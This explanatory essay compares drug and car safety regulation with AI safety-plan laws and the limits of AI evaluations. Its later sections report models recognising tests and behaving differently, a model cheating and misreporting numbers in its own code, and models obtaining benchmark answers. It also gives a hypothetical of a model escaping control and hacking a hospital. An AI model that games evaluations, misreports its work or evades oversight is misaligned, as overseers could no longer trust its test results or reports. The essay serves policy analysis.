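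A NHTSA study tracked how deadly the average car on the road was from 1960 to 2012, after removing the effects of better roads, medicine and driving. The risk usually fell slowly, because new equipment spreads only as people replace old cars. It fell abruptly only between 1984 and 1988, when state seat belt laws got millions of people to use belts that had been in their cars for years.

### How many lives belts have saved

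*Lives Saved Calculations for Seat Belts and Frontal Air Bags* (Glassbrenner and Starnes, 2009) explains how NHTSA uses data on people who died in crashes to estimate how many lives seat belts have saved. NHTSA can't get this number by counting survivors because nobody can tell which of them would have died without a belt. Survivors also have a reason to tell the police they were wearing one, even if they weren't.

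The calculation needs a figure for effectiveness, e, which is the share of people in otherwise fatal crashes who survive if they wear a belt. Researchers can estimate it from cars that carried two people. Suppose that when neither wears a belt, drivers and passengers die equally often, but when only the driver wears one, 55 drivers die for every 100 passengers. Each pair was in the same crash, so the belt is the likely reason for the difference. That makes e 0.45, which is NHTSA's actual figure for the front seats of cars.

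Now suppose that D people died while wearing belts. They are the fraction 1 − e whom the belts failed to save, so the number of belted people in otherwise fatal crashes was D/(1 − e). The belts saved a fraction e of them:

lives saved = D × e/(1 − e)

If 10,000 people die while wearing seat belts, and belts prevent 45% of the deaths that would occur without them (e = 0.45), then belts saved about 8,200 lives. This estimate is quite sensitive to e, falling to about 6,700 at 0.40 and rising to 10,000 at 0.50.

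NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2017 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2019) uses this method with separate values of e for different seats and vehicles. It estimates that seat belts saved 14,955 people in 2017 and would have saved another 2,549 if everyone had worn one. The agency credits all vehicle safety technology with saving 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. Seat belts account for 329,715 of them, more than half, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*.

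Deaths per mile travelled fell by 81% over the same period. Safer vehicles cut the risk by 56%, and everything else, including better roads, less drunk driving and an older population of drivers, cut it by 57%. (These effects multiply, so the remaining risk is 0.44 × 0.43, or about 19% of the original.) Safer vehicles therefore account for roughly half of the decline, including the effect of the laws and campaigns that got people to wear belts.

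*Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) estimates that vehicle safety technology cost just over $1 trillion from 1968 to 2019, including the fuel needed to carry its weight. It values the benefits at $17.3 trillion, or $3.7 trillion counting only avoided economic losses such as medical bills and missed work. NHTSA was evaluating its own requirements, but even half of the lower benefit figure would exceed the cost. Carmakers would have adopted some of the technology anyway, so the paper attributes 56% of the costs and 63% of the net benefits to NHTSA's requirements.

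### Do safer cars make drivers careless?

NHTSA's formula doesn't account for any effect of seat belts on the number of crashes. If belts made people drive faster and crash more often, its total of lives saved would include people whom belts saved in crashes that belts had helped to cause.

In 1975 Sam Peltzman, the economist who criticised the 1962 drug law, argued that drivers accept some danger in return for getting somewhere sooner, so they will drive less carefully if a crash becomes less likely to kill them. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without the new safety equipment. A 20% rise in potentially fatal crashes would cancel that gain. It would also leave pedestrians worse off, because they would face more crashes and seat belts don't protect them.

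Peltzman tested the idea much as he had with drugs, by projecting from the years before regulation. About as many people died on the roads from 1966 to 1972 as he predicted would have died without regulation. He concluded that riskier driving had offset almost all of the safety gain.

However, Peltzman was trying to detect a very small effect. NHTSA estimated that even in 1975, safety technology had reduced the risk in the average car by less than 10%, because so many older cars were still in use and so few people wore their belts. Meanwhile, baby boomers reaching driving age pushed deaths up. A prediction would have to be very accurate to reveal such a small effect among such large changes. John Graham and Steven Garber reanalysed the data in 1984 and found that reasonable changes to Peltzman's statistical model made the regulations appear to save lives.

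State belt laws provided a better test, because they came into force at different times and caused large jumps in use. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared states from 1983 to 1997. If belts made people reckless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen as more drivers buckled up. Cohen and Einav found no significant increase, and total deaths fell.

They also found that the laws had saved considerably fewer lives than NHTSA's method implied. One likely reason is that cautious people are the first to start wearing belts. Unbelted people make up about 9% of those whom observers see in front seats by day, but 48.4% of the vehicle occupants who die, according to the National Safety Council. Lack of protection explains only part of that gap, because if belted and unbelted people had equally severe crashes equally often, an effectiveness of 45% would put the unbelted share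 of deaths at only about 15%. Some of the remaining gap arises because the observers don't cover night-time driving or back seats, but people who refuse belts also tend to crash more. A law that persuades only the more cautious of them will save fewer lives than the formula predicts.

Some drivers surely take more risks in safer cars, but the evidence suggests they don't take enough to cancel the benefit of a seat belt.

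### When the driver is software

A crash test works because a collision with a wall is much the same every time. Driving software has to handle an endless variety of situations, such as a child behind a parked van or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and a developer could tune it to pass a test on any fixed list of them.

A company also cannot simply drive test cars until it has proved that they are as safe as human drivers. About 1.1 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the rule of three, which also limits what drug trials can show about rare side effects, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover that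 distance, and the company would have replaced the software many times by then.

Regulators have therefore begun to examine manufacturers as well as their cars. On 24 June 2026 the UN forum that sets international vehicle rules adopted its first regulations for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer must have internal procedures for finding and controlling hazards, called a safety management system, from design until the vehicles are retired. UN News (2026) reports that auditors must check this system and that the manufacturer must show that its simulations are credible. The manufacturer must also present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the driverless system is safe enough for its intended use.

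According to GlobalAutoRegs, the rules still include tests but rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring on the road than on pass marks. The January draft required a system to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026). People can disagree about whether software meets that description, but not about a measurement like 63 millimetres of chest compression.

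The UN adopted two parallel texts because countries regulate cars in different ways. One is for countries that use type approval, where an authority can refuse a vehicle if the safety case doesn't convince it. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard of "careful and competent human drivers". The government planned for pilot services to start in spring 2026 and for the Act to be fully in force in the second half of 2027.

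The other text suits countries with self-certification, including the United States, where it will have no force unless NHTSA adopts it through its own procedures. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft avoided explicit performance metrics. That could make it difficult to adopt under US law, which requires objective standards, a requirement that has already caused problems over the description of a crash-test dummy. For now NHTSA relies mostly on oversight after sale. Companies have had to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021, and the agency can seek a recall for faulty software as it can for a faulty ignition switch. A safety case is much closer than a seat belt standard to what AI developers now have to write, although a carmaker seeking type approval must also persuade an authority that its argument is good enough.

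## Where do the two comparisons hold for AI, and where do they fail?

Drug and car regulation differ from each other about as much as either differs from a safety plan law, so the table compares all three one feature at a time. The car column describes crash safety in the United States.

| | Drugs | Cars | AI safety plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the law regulate? | A product, for a stated use | A product | Mainly the company |
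| Who writes the test? | The company, but the FDA judges the results | The government | The company |
| When is proof due? | Before sale | The maker certifies before sale, and the government checks afterwards | By release, but no regulator has to accept it |
| Who bears the harm? | Mostly patients | Occupants and people outside the car | Possibly people who never used the model |
| Does the product change after approval? | Rarely | Rarely, apart from software updates | Often |
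| Can the maker recall it? | Yes, though it can take years | Yes, for repair | Yes if the company hosts it, no if it has published the model |
| How well do experts understand the hazard? | Well, except for rare side effects | Very well | Poorly |

Drug companies design their own tests, a practice people often object to in AI developers. But drug companies can't decide for themselves whether the results are good enough.

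### What the three industries share

With drugs, cars and AI, the maker knows more about its product than the regulator does. Some GM employees knew about the faulty ignition switch for more than a decade before the recall. Outsiders learned about weaknesses in GPT-6.1 Astra from its developer, OpenAI. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved at long, difficult tasks but still fell short at staying within its permissions and reporting its actions, according to IT之家.

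Bank regulators deal with the same problem by employing a lot of people, and AI developers face no comparable oversight. Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners in American government agencies, and regulators see hundreds of figures from each bank every quarter.

Competition also discourages caution in AI, mostly because safety work delays releases. A seat belt, by contrast, cost Ford about $5 and didn't delay the car. Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026, so a rival that spent three extra months on testing could end up a version behind. A regulator that imposed the same delay on everyone would remove that disadvantage, at least among the companies under its jurisdiction.

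Cars and AI models can both harm people who had no say in the sale. A car can kill a pedestrian, and an epidemic started with a model's help could kill people who had never used a computer. This makes the case for regulation stronger than it was for seat belts. A seat belt protects the person who pays for it, yet few of Ford's customers ordered one. Hardly anyone will pay extra for a chatbot that is less likely to help a stranger make a weapon.

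Car exhaust is a closer parallel to AI than car crashes are. The buyer of a cleaner car gets almost none of the benefit, and emissions are the part of American car regulation that requires approval in advance.

### A measured hazard and a stated use

By the time Congress passed the vehicle safety act, researchers had enough crash records to work out how often a seat belt would help. Nobody has yet recorded an epidemic that began with an AI model's help, but four years without one would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a yearly chance as high as 53%. The real risk may be tiny, but we can't establish that from so short a record.

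Drug regulators have a better idea than AI testers of which harms to look for. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage, which doctors can define, measure and follow to its consequences. For AI, they argue, even the list of possible harms is incomplete, and testers tend to examine the scenarios they have already imagined. Stress tests of financial institutions had a similar gap before the 2008 crisis, because regulators didn't test for a large enough fall in house prices.

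Developers therefore tend to describe catastrophic risk in words. In its system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. Readers can't tell from these ratings whether Anthropic thinks the risk has doubled or grown a hundredfold.

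None of this justifies the strictest possible rule. Carpenter and Ezell warn against regulating as if the end of the world were likely just because we can imagine it.

The second big difference is that a drug has a stated use. The FDA can weigh a cancer drug's benefits against its side effects because it knows who will take the drug and why. A general-purpose model might help people do homework, file tax returns or make a nerve agent, and no single trial can weigh all of these uses together. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, concludes that FDA methods fit best where a company has built a model into a product with a specific purpose. The institute thinks it may be impossible to list every possible harm from the underlying model, and suggests learning from how financial regulators handle risks to the whole system.

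The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) had been more optimistic and set out what FDA-style oversight of the underlying models might look like. AI Now's argument is convincing for a tool that screens job applicants. It works less well for catastrophic risk, because the information about pathogens that a model contains doesn't depend on which product a company builds around it. A regulator that examined a homework app and a tax app separately could miss that information in both.

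A single AI product is also hard to define. A drug is a particular molecule, but a developer or customer can change a model by training it further or by connecting it to software that lets it browse the web and run programs. Carpenter and Ezell point out that either change can alter the risk, and ask when a modified model should count as new. Drug regulators can learn from experience by combining reports from thousands of patients, because all of them took the same drug, but an incident involving one version of a model may reveal little about the next.

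### Before release and after it

A check at the point of sale comes too late to prevent some of the harm an AI model could do. An unapproved drug is unlikely to hurt anyone while it sits on a shelf, but a model can cause harm before its developer has finished testing it. The incidents that led Anthropic to revise its assessment happened during evaluations. Before a model is sold, a thief could also copy it, or the model could misuse the access that staff have given it for their own work.

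The FDA also has an earlier check: a company must submit its plans to the agency before it gives a new drug to the first volunteer. The equivalent for AI might be requiring permission to train a very large model or to use one inside the company. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs, or even for running the data centres where they take place. This would intrude on companies much more than a check before release, and the government would need to know what they were building. Carpenter and Ezell think the government might know, because training at this scale takes so much computing power that its suppliers could notice.

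After release, a developer's ability to withdraw a model depends on who holds the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. If customers reach the model through the developer's computers, the developer can switch it off for everyone at once, which no carmaker can do with a faulty car. But some developers publish their weights for anyone to copy, and weights can also be stolen. Whoever has the file can run the model privately and train away its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

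AI Now notes that even the FDA becomes much less effective once a product is on sale, as its long struggle to withdraw the drug Makena showed. Developers cannot recall model weights at all once they are published, so publishing them needs stronger evidence than offering the same model as a service.

### What 10,000 clean tests prove

Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 requests, chosen at random from the kinds people will send, and finds no dangerous answers. By the rule of three, which also limits what drug trials can show, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. The model could therefore still give about 300,000 dangerous answers in a billion uses. Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models handle billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

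The 300,000 is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. Most failures would do no damage, because the person asking was only curious or couldn't have used the answer. The total also depends heavily on what the developer counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does the same multiplication with three definitions of failure, from harmful answers only to a broad one that includes gibberish.

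Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a billion uses would take 3 billion tests with no failures. *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, describes the same problem for driverless cars. AI tests are much quicker than driving, but a person or another model still has to judge each answer.

Real evaluations are often smaller than the one in the example. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that ran an OpenAI model 2,800 times and found none of the misconduct it tested for. That result is still consistent with a failure rate of about 1 in 900, which would mean more than a million failures in a billion uses.

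The limit is also weaker for any one kind of request. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, notes that the rule of three applies to subgroups such as older patients. If only 100 of the developer's 10,000 requests concern biology, the failure rate for biology could be as high as 3 in 100.

Asking a model each question only once can also be misleading, since its answer may differ each time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures in every model tested when researchers repeated identical prompts. Even with the randomness setting at zero, about 5.5% of the answers were failures.

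A test that finds no failures is only as reliable as its method of detecting them, so *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm. One tester of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 almost missed a failure by not looking closely enough. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice describes skimming work that an automated grader had marked as cheating and suspecting that the grader was wrong. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

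Researchers have found ways to estimate rare failures without billions of tests. Jones and colleagues measure how likely each request is to produce a bad answer, even if the model happened to give a good one. They then use the ten riskiest requests to predict how risky the worst request in a larger set will be. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

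Reichherzer and colleagues instead estimate a safety-trained model's failure rate from less safe versions of it. Safety training makes a failure rare by changing the probabilities with which a model picks its next word. They reverse that change, continuing past the original model until failures are common enough to count, and then extrapolate back to the safer version. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate they measured directly. For one small model, about 1,000 graded answers were enough to estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000.

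That is a big improvement, though 1 in 100,000 would still mean 10,000 failures in a billion uses. The method also requires full access to the model before and after safety training, which developers have but outside testers usually don't unless the developer has published both versions.

### When the tests don't resemble use

All these figures assume that the tests are a fair sample of how people will use the model. Drug trials come reasonably close to this because patients aren't trying to make the drug hurt them, but some of a model's users are trying to make it fail, and they can keep trying. At a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, which the clean tests can't rule out, someone who automated 10,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. Someone who learned from each refusal would probably need fewer attempts.

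The other problem is that AI models can detect when they are being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did in the emissions scandal. Volkswagen programmed its cars to do this, while AI models seem to have developed the ability without anyone intending it.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts from tests and real use and asked which came from tests. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each American company's newest model did better than its predecessors. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within months.

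A model that recognises a test can spoil it directly. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where a model worked out which test it was taking and obtained the answers. The concern for safety, however, is that models may behave better when they recognise a test, and the evidence on this conflicts.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks, both in tests and in ordinary use, much as researchers checked Volkswagen's test results by measuring its cars on the open road. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for raised or lowered its score substantially, depending on whether that description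 was right. These tests therefore probably made the models look less safe than they were, whereas Volkswagen's software made its cars look cleaner than they were.

peralice found something closer to the Volkswagen pattern. In a test that tempted models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time. When the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour", the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment with a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. It is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's result, because the added line gave away what the test was measuring as well as the fact that it was a test.

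Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and, in 43% of them, found signs that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. The figure for Opus 5, an earlier model, was 32%. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been.

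Testers can't rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal whether it has recognised a test. Anthropic acknowledged in June 2026 that Mythos 5 didn't always mention it when it had. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this kind of awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

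Evaluations are still good at revealing danger. If a model gives a tester workable instructions for a weapon even once, it can do so. A test that finds nothing dangerous is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, and that evidence gets weaker as models become better at recognizing tests.

### What survives of the drug comparison

When the evidence is this inconclusive, whether a model is released depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Doubt favours release if a regulator must prove that the model is dangerous, but favours waiting if the developer must prove that it is safe enough.

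The AI Now Institute attributes the FDA's power to the fact that a company can't sell a drug without convincing the agency, whereas large technology firms can treat a fine as a business expense. This requirement also produced much of what scientists know about how drugs work, because companies had to pay for the research. But when the institute compared the FDA's powers with American proposals for AI up to early 2024, it found that legislators had mostly borrowed other parts of the system. Many bills would have required risk assessments, and some would have required incident reports or public registers. A few included licences, but none would have let a regulator ban a category of AI system, as the FDA can with medical devices.

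Carpenter and Ezell explain that a regulator's power to refuse approval improves testing. Companies usually want to launch sooner than a regulator would let them, so they run more tests than they otherwise would and follow the regulator's methods more closely. A reputation for hiding bad results could also delay their future products. The pressure eases after approval. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

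Even so, Carpenter and Ezell doubt that an FDA for AI would work yet. Their main reasons are that a government would struggle to enforce the testing, and that drug approval relies on large samples and well-defined risks, which AI lacks. They don't think these problems are permanent, since drug approval and the science of clinical trials took decades to develop. But they also see a weakness in waiting for AI regulation to develop the same way, because drug laws advanced after disasters, and the worst AI disasters might be impossible to recover from.

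They object mostly to the form of the test, and the law can keep the burden of proof on developers without it. Frances Kelsey could turn down thalidomide before anyone had linked it to birth defects because the law required the company to satisfy her. A rule like that protects people from hazards nobody has identified, and AI regulators face hazards of that kind.

A burden of proof that nobody can meet amounts to a ban. If no number of tests can prove a model safe, a cautious regulator could refuse every one. The FDA avoids this problem by requiring evidence that a drug's benefits outweigh its known risks, rather than proof that it is harmless. An AI regulator would need a similarly achievable standard and better evidence of the benefits, which AI Now says is also missing. Under the UN's type-approval rules for driverless vehicles, a manufacturer has to convince an authority with a safety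 case, which shows how a regulator could assess AI models without fixed pass marks.

Even if its model had passed 10,000 tests, an AI developer in that position would still have to explain why those tests resembled real use and why the model's behaviour wouldn't change outside them. The developer is better placed than anyone else to find out whether both are true.

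## What do the laws now in force require of a safety plan?

California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. The EU requires developers to assess and reduce the risks from the most capable models, and developers usually use a safety plan to show that they comply.

In December 2026 only the Californian and European rules are in force. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's law starts on the same day, but developers there won't need a plan until 2028.

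### California's law and its two copies

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The law requires a safety plan only from a "large frontier developer", which is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

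The count of operations includes any later training the developer adds. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for a model's original training and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies.

Under the revenue test, a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but nothing yet to sell could train the most powerful model in the world without writing a safety plan. It would still have to publish some basic facts about the model on release and report serious incidents, but the law sets no fine if it does neither. Legislators acknowledged in the law's findings that they might later have to address the smaller companies it leaves out.

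The plan must explain how the developer approaches ten topics. These include its capability thresholds and how it tests for them, the safeguards it applies based on the results, and how it reviews the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The other topics are outside assessors, industry and international standards, the security of unreleased model weights, incidents, internal governance, updates to the plan, and the risks of internal use.

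A large developer must review its plan at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. With each new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Companies may black out trade secrets and security details, but they must describe the kind of information they removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years.

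New York ended up with nearly the same law as California. Governor Hochul signed the agreed changes to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, which Bores introduced in the New York State Assembly (2026), replaced the version the legislature had passed with a text that mostly follows California's word for word. It dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

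New York added an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules on what developers must report or publish. Large developers must pay a share of the office's costs and file a statement naming their owners and contacts. Without a current statement, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This requirement resembles a licence, except that the office collects information about the company and doesn't judge the model.

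Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has a similar filing requirement and covers the same ten topics. From 2028, a large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an emerging patchwork in the three state laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center thinks the states deliberately coordinated them. "Standard" better describes the requirements for the plan itself, since one document can satisfy all three states. The deadlines, the audits and the officials who receive the reports differ by state.

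Illinois, like California before it, requires an anonymous channel through which staff can report dangers, with monthly updates for the employee who made the report. New York's law has no protection for whistleblowers. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary mistakenly credits Illinois with going further than California by requiring the channel, so summaries are worth checking against the statutes.

### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

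California deliberately let companies decide what their plans say under SB 53. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom consulted experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, outlined the approach now known as "trust but verify".

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie study with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI changes so quickly that detailed rules written now may lock in precautions that don't work, but if policymakers wait until they know more, serious harm may come first. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence that later laws can use. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so they design the precautions and disclose the evidence behind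 them, while government bodies check their claims.

Legislatures have good reason not to write a specific test into law, because nobody yet knows what test a model should have to pass and any choice would be a guess.

California's SB 53 provides few outside checks on whether a developer follows its safety plan. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and confidential summaries about internal use of models. Safety staff can report violations without retaliation, and the attorney general can sue over a false statement. But the law doesn't require an audit or let the office inspect a model or demand test results. A plan must describe the developer's approach to using outside assessors, but a developer that uses none could arguably comply by saying so.

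The Carnegie study accepts that California has more to do. It calls for stronger outside evaluation and for giving the government enough information about serious incidents. It also treats some basic questions as still open a year after the law passed, including how detailed plans should be. Two of its authors have a stake in the subject. Cuéllar now works at Anthropic, and Michael Chen has joined the office that administers SB 53.

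The public will see little of the evidence from incidents. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's yearly anonymised summaries begin only in 2027, with New York's following in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Because there are so few large developers, the summaries may have to leave out most of the useful detail to avoid identifying the company involved.

### The European route to a plan

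The EU AI Act doesn't itself require a safety plan. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, regardless of the developer's revenue.

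The plan comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments. Developers can decline to sign the code and show compliance another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign.

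A signatory's plan must contain more than an American one. For the main systemic risks, it must define measurable tiers of dangerous capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It must describe the safeguards for each tier and justify why the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin in case tests understate what the model can do. It must also estimate when the company will build a model that passes the highest tier reached so far. Signatories promise to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they have judged the risk acceptable.

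The Code also covers more kinds of harm than California's law, which counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without supervision, or evading control. The Code adds harmful manipulation and directs developers to look for other risks themselves.

Europe and the American states differ most over who can read the plan. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, receives the unredacted plan. The public gets a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. In California anyone can read the published plan, but the law gives officials no express right to see what the company has redacted.

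The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. A July 2026 amendment to the Act delayed many of its rules for high-risk AI systems, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, but did not change the dates for the duties on the most capable models.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
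| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; plan and audits from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Who needs a plan | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Signatories with a systemic-risk model, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What the plan covers | Ten topics | Same ten, "in detail" | Same ten | Risk tiers, safeguards, acceptable risk, forecasts, responsibilities, updates |
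| What the public sees | Plan and a report on each new model | Same | Same, plus the redacted audit report | Summaries, if necessary |
| What officials receive | Summaries of internal-use risks | Same, plus ownership statement | Same as New York, plus the redacted audit report | Full plan and full report on each model |
| Deadline after a plan change | 30 days, to the public | 30 days, to the public | 30 days, to the public | 5 business days, to the AI Office |
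| Deadline after an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| If lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Models in use only inside the company

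The state laws require a developer to publish a public report only when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. A company can therefore use a powerful model for its own work for months before selling it, or indefinitely, without having to publish a report during that time.

California, New York and Illinois address catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models through the safety plan and confidential reports. The plan must cover this risk, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send officials a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer chooses the alternative schedule, while in New York and Illinois officials must agree to it. Because the duty to report covers "any assessment", a company that does few assessments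 will have little to send.

In Europe, signatories must run lighter tests at set points throughout a model's life, for example after a certain amount of training. The full assessment and the report to the AI Office are not due until the company is about to put the model on the market. But the report must also describe how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, including by using other AI models. The AI Office should therefore learn something about systems still in the laboratory.

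### What counts as an incident

A short deadline is useful only if the developer has to report the event. In the three states, the theft of a model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and quietly kept it, the developer would not have to report the theft under SB 53. A loss of control also generally counts only if it hurts someone.

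The main exception is that a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. This applies only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

Under the European Code, developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, whether or not it injures anyone. The Code's examples of such breaches include a model copying its own weights out of the company. This rule is better for early warning than one triggered only by injury, because it allows action before anyone uses a stolen model.

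### One company, four sets of deadlines

Suppose that in 2028, after Illinois's plan requirement has begun, a developer with $600 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the states' threshold and 20 times the EU's. The developer operates in all three states, sells in Europe and has signed the Code.

A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the EU threshold. It must approve its safety plan within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. New York and Illinois require a current ownership statement before the company develops the model there.

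By release day, the company must publish its report on the model for the three states. One document can satisfy all three, provided that the risk summaries are machine-readable, as Illinois requires. The AI Office gets a much fuller report, with all the relevant test results and at least five random samples of the model's output from each relevant test. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest.

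Suppose the company makes a material change to its plan on Wednesday 1 March, raising the capability threshold at which it must tighten security. It doesn't need anyone's permission. The company must give the AI Office the new version by 8 March, with a record of what changed and why. It has until 31 March to publish the change and its reasons in the three states, so it could release another model under the weaker plan before the public finds out.

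At 9 a.m. on Monday 3 April the company learns that its model, working without supervision, escaped its user's control and broke into the computers of a Belgian hospital, and that a patient died as a result. The state laws apply even though the victim was in Belgium, because their definitions of an incident don't depend on where the harm occurs. The company must report as follows:

| | Who receives the report | Deadline |
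|---|---|---|
| New York | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | 9 a.m. on 6 April |
| Illinois | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | 9 a.m. on 6 April |
| EU | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 8 April |
| California | The Office of Emergency Services | 18 April |

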